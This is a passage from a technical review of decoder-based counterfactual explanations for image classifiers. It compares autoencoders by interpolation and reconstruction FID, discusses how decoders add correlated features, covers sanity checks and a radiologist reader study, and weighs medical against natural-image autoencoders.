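Xu and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with a VAE trained on two images. A VAE adds noise to each code, so the decoder can confuse the two images if their codes are close together. Pushing the codes far apart prevents this and lowers the reconstruction error, but leaves an empty region between them where the decoder has no training. The correlations can't establish that this is the whole explanation, because they come from only 13 autoencoders, which differ in size and design as well as in how well they reconstruct.

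*Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (Beißwenger, Dihlmann and Lensch, October 2026) compared more of these scores. An image tokenizer is an autoencoder that supplies codes to an image generator.

| Autoencoder | FID of reconstructions | FID of decoded midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion VAE | 0.62 | 59.91 |
| VA-VAE | 0.28 | 19.57 |
| MAETok | 0.58 | 14.42 |
| InterpTok | 0.60 | 4.30 |

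The Stable Diffusion VAE and MAETok reconstruct images about equally well, but the Stable Diffusion VAE is four times worse at decoding the midpoint between two images' codes. VA-VAE has by far the best reconstructions and is still worse than MAETok between codes. Even MAETok's midpoints decode to blurry overlays of the two source images, much like the pixel averages that using latent space was supposed to avoid.

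InterpTok is their own model, which they made by training MAETok further on mixtures of two codes, (1 − α)a + αb. No correct image exists for a mixture, so they used two substitutes. A second network compares the decoded mixture with each source image and penalises it if it looks less real. Another penalty keeps the result at the right point between the sources:

(d_A / (d_A + d_B) − α)²

where d_A and d_B are its pixel distances from the two reconstructions. Without this term, the decoder could satisfy the second network by copying one of the sources.

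Training only the decoder, with MAETok's encoder unchanged, reduced the midpoint FID to about 4.5, while the reconstruction FID rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.62. Points between the same codes can therefore decode to good or bad images depending on the decoder, with little difference in reconstruction FID.

Moving to the midpoint between the codes of two photographs is a larger change than most counterfactual edits, and a different kind of change. Xu and colleagues found that in reconstruction-oriented autoencoders, the code nearest to an image's own code often belongs to an image with quite different content. Poor images at midpoints suggest that edited codes may also decode poorly, but they do not measure the error in a particular explanation.

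### Measuring the way from reconstruction to generation

Fang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models*, followed the decoder between reconstruction and generation. Their paper, from September 2026, starts with the code of a real image, mixes it with random noise ε, and has the diffusion or flow model remove the noise before decoding:

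z_noisy = a·E(x) + b·ε,  η = b/(a + b)

When the noise level η is 0, the result is the ordinary reconstruction. At η = 1, nothing of the original image remains, and the model generates a new one. As η increases between these values, the result still resembles the original but depends more on the generator. This procedure is called generation-aware reconstruction, and an FID is computed at each noise level.

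With the larger of two generators, the FID of ordinary reconstructions had a rank correlation of −0.34 with the FID of generated images. At η = 0.8, the correlation was 0.99. Some of this agreement follows from the measure's definition, since it becomes the generation FID as η approaches 1. At η = 0.6, the correlation was 0.84, slightly below the 0.88 for interpolated FID.

The decoder also magnified the mismatch between encoder codes and generated codes. A simple linear test could partly separate the codes themselves, but after the decoder's first block it separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999.

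The intermediate codes are useful for training because each one still has a matching original image. Fang and colleagues froze the encoder and the generator and trained the decoder to recover the originals from codes with η between 0.25 and 0.45. This lowered the FID of generated images from 16.58 to 12.21 for the smallest of four generators and from 9.78 to 7.47 for the largest, but it made ordinary reconstruction less accurate. The FID figures are without guidance, a common technique that improves generated images but makes them somewhat less varied.

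This work studies generation and does not test whether edited images keep the features that a classifier uses. FID would not detect the loss of those features in a particular patient's scan. The measurements are most relevant to counterfactual methods that add noise to a code and then remove it under a classifier's guidance, because those methods follow similar steps. Latent shift instead alters a code along a gradient and may reach quite different codes. In Beißwenger and colleagues' comparison, training on noisy codes also did not fix the regions between codes. It left MAETok's midpoint FID at 12.6 and more than doubled its reconstruction FID.

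### How distance decides what counts as a small change

A counterfactual should change the input as little as possible, which requires a way to measure the size of a change. For f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂, the shortest change that raises the output by 1 is (0.1, 0.3), so most of the change is in x₂. If a unit of x₂ counts as ten times as long as a unit of x₁, the shortest change becomes about (0.92, 0.03). Most of the change is now in x₁, so the explanation is different even though the classifier is the same and the decoder could be perfect.

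Plain gradient steps treat every direction in latent space alike, which leaves the choice of distance to the accidents of the decoder's training. An explicit alternative measures a small change δ in the code by the change it causes in the decoded image:

length² = δᵀJᵀGJδ

The matrix G sets how much each change in the image counts. If G is the identity matrix, this is ordinary pixel distance.

Pegios and colleagues use a VAE decoder that produces an uncertainty σ along with its average output μ, and they measure length with J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ. The uncertainty rises away from the training codes, so steps into empty regions count as long and the search tends to avoid them. On census data, after 150 steps, the counterfactuals' average distance from the data was 0.05, compared with 0.41 for plain gradient steps. They flipped 97% of predictions, compared with 99% for plain gradient steps, but the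 method was slower and had flipped only 70% after 50 steps.

Pixel distance is a poor guide to how different two photographs look. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, January 2026) replaces it with distance between the features of a robust classifier, one trained to resist adversarial examples. Static that fools an ordinary network has little effect on a robust one's features, so a large change in those features usually corresponds to a visible change in the image.

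Their method starts with a path of latent codes from the input to a real image of the target class. It adjusts the intermediate codes to minimise

½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/Δt) · ‖hₖ(D(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(D(zᵢ))‖²

where hₖ gives the robust network's features at layer k, wₖ corrects for the size of the layer, and Δt is the spacing of the points. This is the squared change in features, added up over successive images, and the path that minimises it is a geodesic. The method then frees the endpoint and pulls it towards the input for as long as the explained classifier still assigns the target class.

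They compared it with four methods on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, using StyleGAN2 as the decoder throughout. REVISE is an older method that penalises pixel distance. "Plain latent steps" is Dombrowski and colleagues' procedure applied to StyleGAN2, and the next two rows show two versions of Pegios and colleagues' method.

| Method | Predictions flipped | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin |
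|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| Plain latent steps | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| Pixel distance through the decoder | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Distance in the explained classifier's features | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| Perceptual geodesics | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

Every method flipped at least 92% of the predictions, but only the geodesics clearly reached the target class as measured by robust FID and semantic margin. Robust FID is FID computed with a robust network. The semantic margin is positive if the counterfactual lies among real images of the target class in a robust network's features. All five methods used the same generator, so its quality cannot explain the differences. REVISE stayed closer to the originals than the geodesics in pixel distance (0.73 against 1.14), but its robust distance was almost nine times theirs (2.70 against 0.31).

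The distance may not account for the whole improvement, because the new method also starts from a real image of the target class. Zaher and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate experiment, where they interpolated between images and changed only the distance. Pixel distance gave incoherent blends, an ordinary network's features gave better transitions that still faded and jumped, and the robust features gave smooth ones. That comparison relies on how a few examples look. The numerical scores also favour the method somewhat, because they reward closeness in robust features, which the method optimises, although they use a different robust network to measure it.

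A robust distance can also hide features that the classifier uses. Zaher and colleagues explain ordinary classifiers, which may rely on fragile patterns that a robust network ignores. If such a pattern is a faint scanner mark that varies between hospitals, the explanation is easier to read because it omits a feature that affects real predictions.

### What a decoder needs besides low error

For an explanation, the part of the code that the method edits must affect the features of interest. The decoder must also produce realistic images from edited codes, across the range and directions of the edits. The search must use a distance that penalizes invisible changes but still allows changes to the features the classifier actually uses.

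These requirements can conflict with accurate reconstruction and with one another. A code that can represent every faint mark can also represent more static, and a decoder that turns any altered code into a natural image may do so by smoothing away the mark. The right balance depends on the classifier and the question, so an autoencoder's published reconstruction scores aren't enough to determine it. For example, someone who reuses an autoencoder to look for scanner marks needs to know whether editing the code can add and remove them, even if the autoencoder reconstructs them perfectly.

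## Separating what the model uses from what the decoder adds

A decoder can add changes to an explanation as well as omit them. It learns from real images, in which many features occur together, so editing one feature tends to change the features that usually appear with it, whether or not the explained model responds to them. For example, a counterfactual face might gain both a smile and lipstick even if the classifier responds only to the smile.

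### How correlated detail gets in

Suppose images have two features, x₁ for smiling and x₂ for make-up. Each has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, and their correlation is 0.8. The classifier is f(x) = x₁, so it ignores make-up. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, this decoder matches the data exactly:

D(z) = (z₁, 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂)

The gradient of f(D(z)) with respect to the code is (1, 0), so latent shift raises z₁ and leaves z₂ unchanged. The decoded image moves in the direction (1, 0.8), so make-up changes 80% as much as the smile, although make-up does not affect the classifier's output.

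This decoder reproduces every image perfectly and can draw every combination of the two features. The code change (1, −1.33) would add a smile without make-up, but it is 1.67 times as long, so a search for short latent changes avoids it. For any linear decoder with Jacobian J and standard Gaussian codes, JJᵀ is the covariance matrix of the decoded data. If the classifier is also linear, a latent gradient step changes each feature in proportion to its covariance with the classifier's output. The resulting picture shows which features accompany a high output in the decoder's training data, but the classifier may use only some of them. The same mechanism keeps a well-trained flow's edits realistic, so better training does not remove it.

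When x₁ and x₂ are perfectly correlated, the decoder needs only one latent number z and can output D(z) = (z, z). A classifier that responds only to x₁, one that responds only to x₂ and one that averages the two all give f(D(z)) = z. Their explanations are therefore identical, and no counterfactual from this decoder could distinguish them.

Text prompts do not solve the problem. According to *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), latent diffusion models controlled by text often rely on biases from their training data, because a prompt does not specify which features cause which.

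Researchers often test whether a counterfactual method can reveal a learned correlation by creating an extreme one, such as a dataset in which every man smiles and no woman does. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, object that real datasets contain many partial correlations instead. They propose a score called correlation difference:

CD = Σₐ |c_qa − c^M_qa|

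Here c_qa is the correlation in the dataset's labels between the target attribute q and another attribute a. The second term, c^M_qa, is the correlation between the changes that the counterfactual method M makes to the two attributes. Lower scores are better. The paper's diffusion method scored 2.30 on celebrity faces, compared with 2.36 for DiVE, an older latent-space method. But the score doesn't measure whether the classifier responds to attribute a. A method could get a perfect score by copying the dataset's correlations, even if the classifier responds only to the mouth.

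### Taking realism from the classifier instead

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, argue that using a generative model moves the task of learning what is realistic from the explained model to a surrogate. A realistic counterfactual may then reflect only what the surrogate learned.

Their example uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. They turned an image of a 9 into a 7 in three ways. A plain search over pixels gave an image almost indistinguishable from the original, and a search for low uncertainty gave what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches a VAE's latent space, gave the most convincing 7. The network assigned all three a very high probability of being a 7, so successfully changing the prediction can't show which image best represents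 what the network has learned about 7s.

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it is a sample from p_θ(x|y), the distribution of inputs for the target class y that the classifier's own parameters θ imply. To obtain this distribution, they treat the negative of the classifier's raw score for the class (its logit) as an energy, and count low-energy inputs as probable. Their method, ECCCo, searches for an input x′ that minimises

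L(f(x′), y) + λ₁·dist(x, x′) + λ₂·E_θ(x′|y) + λ₃·Ω(x′)

The terms push the prediction towards the target class, keep x′ close to the original, and lower both the energy of x′ and the classifier's uncertainty. The uncertainty term, Ω, comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to determine which labels are plausible for an input under the classifier. By default, the search changes the input directly, so it needs no decoder.

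In the table, unfaithfulness is an explanation's average distance from samples generated using the classifier's energy, and implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class. A joint energy model is a classifier that is also trained to generate data.

| Data and classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
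| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | Plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| House prices, joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Plain search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Digits, simple network | ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 |
| | REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| | Plain search | 0.247 | 0.344 |

For the ordinary house-price networks, REVISE gave by far the most realistic counterfactuals, but ECCCo's were closer to what the classifier had learned. For the joint energy models, REVISE matched ECCCo on faithfulness, so a surrogate may do little harm when the model being explained has also learned what the data look like. The evidence is much weaker for images than for tabular data, since the unfaithfulness scores on digits differ by only about 2%.

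The measure also favours ECCCo, which minimises the same energy that generates the comparison samples. More basically, a classifier's predictions do not determine its energy. Adding the same amount c(x) to all class logits at each input x leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but changes the energy. Two classifiers with identical predictions could therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals.

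Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo's counterfactuals are plausible if and only if the classifier has learned realistic explanations of the data. *Do Joint Energy-Based Models Produce More Plausible Counterfactual Explanations?* (Pezzali, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that two of them supervised, did not find this pattern. Pezzali trained ten joint energy models for each of eight combinations of dataset and architecture. The correlation between how poorly a model generated data and how implausible its counterfactuals were ranged from −0.63 to 0.51. Compared with ordinary training, joint energy training made counterfactuals more plausible in two combinations, less plausible in two and about equally plausible in four. The thesis gives reason to doubt the claim but does not refute it, because it used ECCCo without its uncertainty term and with untuned settings.

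### The case for keeping a prior

Defenders of generative models can reply that a search without a prior (a built-in preference for realistic images) returns adversarial noise. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states that a deep network behaves very unpredictably on inputs unlike its data, so a counterfactual that leaves the data manifold becomes an adversarial example. ECCCo illustrates the risk, since it produced less plausible digits than the plain search did.

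Altmeyer and colleagues accept this outcome. They argue that if a classifier has not learned what a 7 looks like, its explanation should not suggest that it has. An image of static is then a fair description of the classifier, but an auditor can't use it to tell whether the classifier relies on a scanner mark.

A method without a decoder can produce more readable edits if it borrows from real images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) starts from images that the classifier labels as diseased. For each one, the tool ReX covers different parts of the image to search for a minimal set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. To explain why another image counts as healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased image and marks a rectangle at the matching location. It then gradually moves the pixel values inside the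 rectangle towards values from the minimal set, and tries a larger rectangle if the prediction does not flip.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain-scan slices and 277 images of skin lesions, and report that its counterfactuals stayed closer to the originals than those of generative methods. The method changes nothing outside the marked area, apart from optionally smoothing its edges, so no decoder can add a feature elsewhere. But it transfers pixel values, not shapes. The classifier might change its prediction because a patch looks unnatural, and it is hard to tell from a patch what a tumour would have to look like for the classifier to detect it. Kelly and colleagues regard a change in prediction caused by something other than disease as a finding, which makes sense for an audit but less so for explaining a diagnosis to a doctor.

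### A reference autoencoder

Anyone who keeps the decoder needs a way to measure how much it contributes to the explanation. *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) does this for a method called ClaDec, which freezes the classifier and trains a decoder to rebuild the input from the activations of one layer. If a detail is missing from the rebuilt image, either the classifier discarded it or the decoder could not reproduce it.

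To separate these causes, Schneider and Vlachos train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, except that its encoder learns to reconstruct images instead of classifying them. They attribute a loss to the classifier only if it appears in ClaDec's image and not in the reference's. These are their reconstruction errors on small images of clothing, with the reference error as a share of ClaDec's:

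| Layer, counted from the output | ClaDec | Reference autoencoder | Reference as share of ClaDec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 28.6 | 8.48 | 30% |
| Third from last | 4.56 | 3.63 | 80% |
| Fifth from last | 1.93 | 1.87 | 97% |

At the fifth layer from the end, almost all of the error would have occurred without the classifier. Someone who compared ClaDec's image only with the input would mistake the limits of decoding for a property of the classifier. A later paper, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022), says that the reference is unnecessary only if it reproduces the originals almost perfectly.

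The images show more than the averages do. One sandal that the classifier got wrong looked like a sneaker when decoded from the third layer from the end, while the reference image still showed a sandal, so the change must have come from the classifier's encoding. With handbags, both images lost the detailed texture. The comparison can't show whether the classifier uses that texture, because the decoder might have failed to draw it whether or not the classifier does.

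The reference is less useful for detecting added detail. In the smile example, suppose a layer of the classifier stores only x₁. A decoder that minimises squared error predicts make-up as 0.8x₁, which recovers 64% of the variation in x₂. A good reference autoencoder also draws the make-up, so the two images look similar, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the layer stores make-up too.

The same averaging may explain why the handbags ClaDec drew looked typical. Schneider and Vlachos take this as a sign that the classifier uses prototypical shapes, but a decoder that averages over all the handbags with similar activations would draw a typical one even if the classifier stored no prototype.

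### Explaining a random classifier

Changes that come from the explainer alone should still appear when the classifier is untrained. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, using photographs, six trained classifiers and a network with random weights. Their method adds noise to a photograph up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, then removes the noise while following the classifier's gradient.

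Because ordinary classifiers have noisy gradients, the method also uses a robust classifier. It projects the robust classifier's gradient to within 30° of the explained classifier's gradient, then follows the result. Each guidance step can therefore have a component perpendicular to the explained classifier's gradient that is up to half the step's length (sin 30° = 0.5).

The table compares the random network with ConvNeXt, an accurate image classifier. The second row gives the range across the other trained classifiers used as judges.

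| | Random network, with robust helper | Random network, without | ConvNeXt, with robust helper | ConvNeXt, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained classifier sees target class | 0% | 0% | 95% | 83% |
| Other classifiers see target class | 14–23% | 0–4% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| LPIPS from the original | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

A random network's gradients contain no information about what a leopard looks like, yet the other classifiers assigned roughly a fifth of the edited images to the target class. This effect almost disappeared without the robust helper, so Väth and colleagues attribute it to the helper and not to the diffusion model. *Back to the Feature* (2025) raises the same concern, that counterfactuals guided by a robust auxiliary model may not reflect the classifier they are meant to explain.

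Väth and colleagues suggest discarding every image that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. This would remove all the random network's images but only about 5% of ConvNeXt's. However, the helper matters for ConvNeXt too. Without it, the edits still flipped ConvNeXt's prediction 83% of the time, but the other classifiers rarely agreed, so Väth and colleagues conclude that the edits are mostly adversarial examples. This supports the case for a prior but also shows that a diffusion model is not always a strong enough one.

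The LPIPS scores show that the diffusion model also contributes to the changes in the photographs. Without the helper, the edited photographs differed from the originals by 0.22 with a random network and 0.25 with ConvNeXt. LPIPS distances are not additive, so these numbers don't give an exact share, but adding and removing noise evidently causes much of the visible change. Subtracting the original from the counterfactual would present that change as part of the explanation.

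Cohen and colleagues ran a more gradual test on chest X-rays. They randomised the classifier's layers one by one, starting at the output, and compared each new attribution map with the original. Across 40 X-rays, the maps from latent shift diverged from the originals faster than the maps from three gradient methods did. The autoencoder stayed the same throughout, so it can't have determined the maps by itself.

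The ranking of the methods is less informative. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) points out that noisy explanations can do well on the randomisation test, because noise lowers the correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation. Some statistics of the network's activations also survive randomisation, so a good explanation may be right to stay similar.

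Correlated details can also pass the test. Replacing f(x) = x₁ with a classifier of some unrelated feature stops the decoder from adding smiles and make-up, so the explanation changes completely, even though the make-up in the original explanation came from the decoder. Testing with random classifiers reveals changes that occur whatever the classifier computes, but not the correlated details that a decoder adds along with a feature the classifier uses.

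### Changing one attribute at a time

Changing each attribute separately and rerunning the classifier identifies these accompanying attributes more directly. In the smile example, adding only the smile raises the output by the full amount, and adding only make-up leaves it unchanged.

*Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, which automates this procedure. It trains a StyleGAN generator together with an encoder and penalises reconstructions that change the classifier's output. It then changes the generator's style coordinates one at a time, measures the effect on the classifier's logit, and keeps the coordinates with the largest average effects.

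Training the generator with the classifier made little difference for some tasks but was essential for others. The table shows the share of 1,000 images that changed class after edits to at most ten coordinates.

| Classifier's task | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age of faces | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
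| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Eye disease in retinal images | 0% | 100% |

The generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy retinas, so no edit could show the disease. But training with the classifier carries its own risk, because it rewards any change that preserves the classifier's output, including faint patterns that only the classifier can detect. A user study is somewhat reassuring, since people matched animations of the same attribute 92% to 98% of the time on faces, leaves, and cats and dogs. The study did not include retinas, where training with the classifier helped most.

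Measuring attributes separately works only if each edit changes one attribute. If one coordinate always changes the smile and the make-up together, an auditor cannot tell from its effect on the classifier which of them matters. The auditor could then copy only the mouth from the counterfactual into the original photograph, though this would leave visible seams. Attributes can also work in combination. If f(x) = x₁x₂, raising either feature from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 0 has no effect, but raising both increases the output to 1. StylEx can build up combinations by adding the most influential attribute at each step, but when no single change has an effect, it has no basis for choosing the first attribute.

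### Whether radiologists noticed the errors

Expert readers might be able to tell when an explanation looks convincing but the prediction is wrong. Cohen and colleagues' reader study can be used to test this. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, reviewed 240 predictions covering six chest conditions. Both saw every X-ray twice, once with three gradient-based attribution maps and once with latent shift's map and animation.

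With latent shift, confidence in correct predictions rose by a statistically significant 0.15 points (p = 0.01). A useful explanation should have lowered confidence in false positives, but it rose by 0.04 points, a change that was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues say the result raises concerns about overconfidence, although some labels may have been wrong.

The gain on correct predictions does not establish that latent shift helped the radiologists tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. That depends on the difference between the two changes, which was 0.11 points. If the 240 pairs of ratings in each group (two readers for each of 120 predictions) were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study also had no condition without an explanation, so the results show only how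 latent shift compares with older maps.

The radiologists' comments were more favourable. Both preferred latent shift, and one said it increased confidence that the model was using the right feature for most conditions. The other suspected that the classifier sometimes predicted a collapsed lung just because the image showed a chest tube, which is a treatment for the condition. Expert readers can therefore suspect a shortcut, even though their average confidence in false positives did not fall.

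The study can't show how much of the radiologists' confidence came from the decoder. An autoencoder tuned to draw these diseases might produce a convincing animation for a wrong prediction as easily as for a correct one. Researchers could test this by mixing in latent-shift animations made with a randomised classifier, without telling the radiologists which were which. If the radiologists trusted those animations as much as the real ones, their confidence would depend on how well the decoder draws and not on what the classifier had learned.

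## When the decoder was trained on other data

People often explain a classifier with a decoder that somebody else trained on faces, photographs or X-rays from another hospital. The explanation then depends on three sets of images: those used to train the decoder, those used to train the classifier, and those being explained. Any two of these sets can differ, and the effect on the explanation depends on which two.

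### Three datasets that can differ

Suppose a classifier was trained on one hospital's X-rays, and a doctor there wants to know why it flagged a new patient. If the decoder was trained on photographs, it may blur or replace parts of the patient's X-ray, which creates a prediction gap and gives every later edit a poor starting point.

Now suppose the patient comes from a second hospital, and the decoder was trained on that hospital's X-rays while the classifier was trained on the first hospital's. The reconstruction can still be excellent. But if the first hospital stamps a marker on its X-rays and the classifier relies on it, a decoder trained on images without the marker is unlikely to draw it in any counterfactual. The classifier's gradients may also be erratic, because they are computed on images unlike those it was trained on.

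In this example the input also differs from the classifier's training data, so the prediction itself may be unreliable whichever decoder the explainer uses. A decoder trained on the first hospital's X-rays may hide this problem by redrawing the second hospital's X-ray in the style of the classifier's training data. The explanation then looks sensible, but it applies to the redrawn image rather than the original X-ray.

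Reconstruction error and the prediction gap mainly detect a mismatch between the decoder and the input. Both can be zero even when the classifier was trained on different data from the decoder.

A new imaging domain is also a different problem from a rare feature within a familiar domain. For a decoder trained on photographs, the whole of a mammogram is unfamiliar. A portrait with a hat, large earrings or a sharply turned head is still a portrait, so a face decoder may reproduce most of it well and fail only on the unusual part. That failure is easy to overlook because the rest of the image looks right.

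*Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (2024) used StyleGAN2 and an encoder called e4e to reconstruct a fractured vertebra. The result looked like the original overall, so the generator could evidently produce vertebrae, but most of the fracture cavity was missing. A diffusion autoencoder kept the shape better.

### What GAN inversion had to give up

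Researchers met this problem early in GAN inversion, which searches for a code that makes the generator reproduce a given photograph. If the photograph contains something the generator rarely produced in training, the search can stay among codes like those used in training, which pulls the content towards the training data. Bau and colleagues' bedroom GAN, for instance, turned a dining table into something like a bed. The search can instead move to other codes that match the pixels better, but edits to those codes may not work.

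Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability*, measured this trade-off. They first train an encoder on real images while keeping the generator fixed. They then refine the code for each image by minimising

‖x − D(z)‖ + λ₁‖F(x) − F(D(z))‖ + λ₂‖z − E(D(z))‖

where F gives the features of an image classifier. The last term penalises a code if the encoder would assign a different code to the image it produces, which keeps the search close to codes the encoder has learned to use.

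They compared this method with Image2StyleGAN, which searches without the last term, on 5,000 photographs of faces:

| | Image2StyleGAN | Search near familiar codes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 0.026 | 0.053 |
| SSIM | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| FID of reconstructions | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| FID after editing | 31.6 | 17.4 |

The unrestricted search halved the pixel error, but its edited images were much less realistic. These faces came from the same collection as the generator's training images, so the conflict is probably sharper for images from elsewhere. (Storing a copy of the image in StyleGAN's noise maps avoids the pixel error, but leaves the code with little to edit.)

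Zhu and colleagues also pasted one person's face into another person's photograph and encoded the result. The reconstruction smoothed the pasted face into its surroundings. That is useful for photo editing but risky for an audit. If someone pasted a hospital marker into an X-ray to see how the explanation changes, an encoder of this kind could smooth the marker away.

### The case for medical training

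Latent diffusion models made a different type of decoder widely available. Their autoencoders are trained on very large collections of photographs and compress an image much less than a GAN's code does. Researchers disagree about whether these autoencoders are good enough for medical images.

Varma, Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *MedVAE* for training autoencoders on medical images. They trained six using 1,052,730 such images. The four two-dimensional models learned only from chest X-rays and mammograms, and the two three-dimensional ones continued training on CT and MRI scans.

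Training the two-dimensional models took two stages. The first combined a perceptual loss, a GAN-style loss and a penalty for changing the image's features in BiomedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text. The second froze the encoder and decoder and trained a few extra layers so that the code itself kept those features. This stage can help a classifier that takes the codes as input, but it doesn't change the decoder.

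Varma and colleagues compared reconstructions using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(R² / mean squared error)

where R is the largest possible pixel value. Higher is better, and a gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error. The table gives results for two-dimensional autoencoders that shrink each image eightfold in height and width.

| Images | Natural-image autoencoder | MedVAE |
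|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| Mammograms | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| Bone X-rays | 33.5 | 34.7 |
| Wrist fractures only | 31.0 | 32.3 |
| Abdominal CT | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| Brain MRI | 29.3 | 29.3 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to explanations, because it covers only the part of the X-ray with the fracture. The gain there corresponds to roughly a quarter less squared error. MedVAE's training data included no bone X-rays, so some of its advantage carried over to new body parts. However, Varma and colleagues made the version in the table by fine-tuning the natural-image autoencoder, so it did not learn from medical images alone.

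The MedVAE paper's evidence on clinical features comes mostly from classifiers trained on the codes. Across five tasks, such as detecting breast cancer and wrist fractures, the average AUC was 0.692 with full-size images. With codes that shrink the image fourfold in each direction, the averages were 0.686 and 0.695 for two versions of MedVAE and 0.632 for the natural-image autoencoder.

This test is a poor guide to what a decoder can restore. Shrinking the images gave an AUC of 0.676, better than the natural-image autoencoder, even though that autoencoder reproduced chest X-rays more accurately (41.5 decibels against 35.5). Varma and colleagues used a classifier that had already learned from ordinary images, trained only its final layer, and averaged the code's channels before using them. These choices favor a code that resembles a small picture, regardless of what information other codes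 contain.

Three radiologists also rated reconstructions of 50 chest X-rays with fractures on a scale from −2 to 2. They scored MedVAE 2.8 points higher than shrinking and then enlarging the image, for overall fidelity and for keeping diagnostic features. They did not rate the natural-image autoencoder, so the study doesn't show that medical training caused the higher scores.

### The case for natural-image autoencoders

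Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026), in *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured reconstruction FID, the FID between original images and their reconstructions. They tested on CT and MRI slices from RadImageNet, a radiology collection, and brain MRI slices from the BraTS tumour dataset.

| Autoencoder | RadImageNet | BraTS |
|---|---|---|
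| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| VA-VAE | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| RAEv2 | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Stable Diffusion | 2.63 | 2.27 |
| MedVAE | 6.35 | 6.43 |

The first four learned from natural images, and all of them beat MedVAE on both datasets. Code size explains part of the gap between MedVAE and the best model, Stable Diffusion 3.5's autoencoder, which stores 16 numbers at each position while this version of MedVAE stores four. But the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder also stores four, and its score was less than half of MedVAE's.

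However, CT and MRI slices were also new to MedVAE, because its two-dimensional models were trained only on X-rays and mammograms. The comparison therefore shows that training on photographs prepared an autoencoder for these scans better than MedVAE's training did, but not how an autoencoder trained on CT and MRI slices would compare. Georgiou and colleagues suspect that limited data and optimisation held MedVAE back, and say they are not claiming that medical training is unhelpful in general.

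The two studies may also disagree because they use different measures. Varma and colleagues found that MedVAE matched or slightly outperformed the natural-image autoencoder on CT and MRI scans by PSNR, which is calculated from pixel error. A decoder that blurs fine texture can have a low pixel error and a high FID, so both results could be correct.

In *UniMedVL*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoder of the image generator FLUX on eight types of medical image, from retinal photographs to ultrasound. Without any medical training, it achieved SSIMs from 0.89 to 0.97. They then fine-tuned the whole autoencoder on medical images and describe the improvement as negligible, but reconstruction FID worsened for all eight types, rising from 5.8 to 30.6 for CT and from 5.4 to 23.3 for chest X-rays, and PSNR improved for only three.

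Such a large decline suggests that something went wrong in the fine-tuning. Ning and colleagues note that their data were not designed for training a reconstruction model. Their results for MedITok, an autoencoder built for medical images, also follow no simple rule. MedITok had a better reconstruction FID than FLUX on MRI (6.3 against 10.6) and endoscopy (10.7 against 11.8), although it shrinks images twice as much in each direction. FLUX did better on the other five image types on which they tested both, by a wide margin on tissue slides (10.0 against 46.5).

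Reconstruction scores can differ between scan types even with the same autoencoder. *SD-FSMIS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the frozen Stable Diffusion autoencoder to help outline organs in scans. The autoencoder scored 34.2 decibels and an SSIM of 0.91 on abdominal MRI, but only 27.5 decibels and 0.82 on abdominal CT, where the squared error was four times as large. The paper describes both as high-fidelity reconstruction.

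Varma and colleagues' autoencoder, a closely related model trained on natural images, scored 38.1 decibels on abdominal CT, more than 10 decibels above Li and colleagues' result. Differences in resolution, cropping and the range of brightness shown probably explain the gap. A published score therefore doesn't help much in predicting how an autoencoder will perform on another hospital's scans.

### Why reconstruction FID cannot settle the matter

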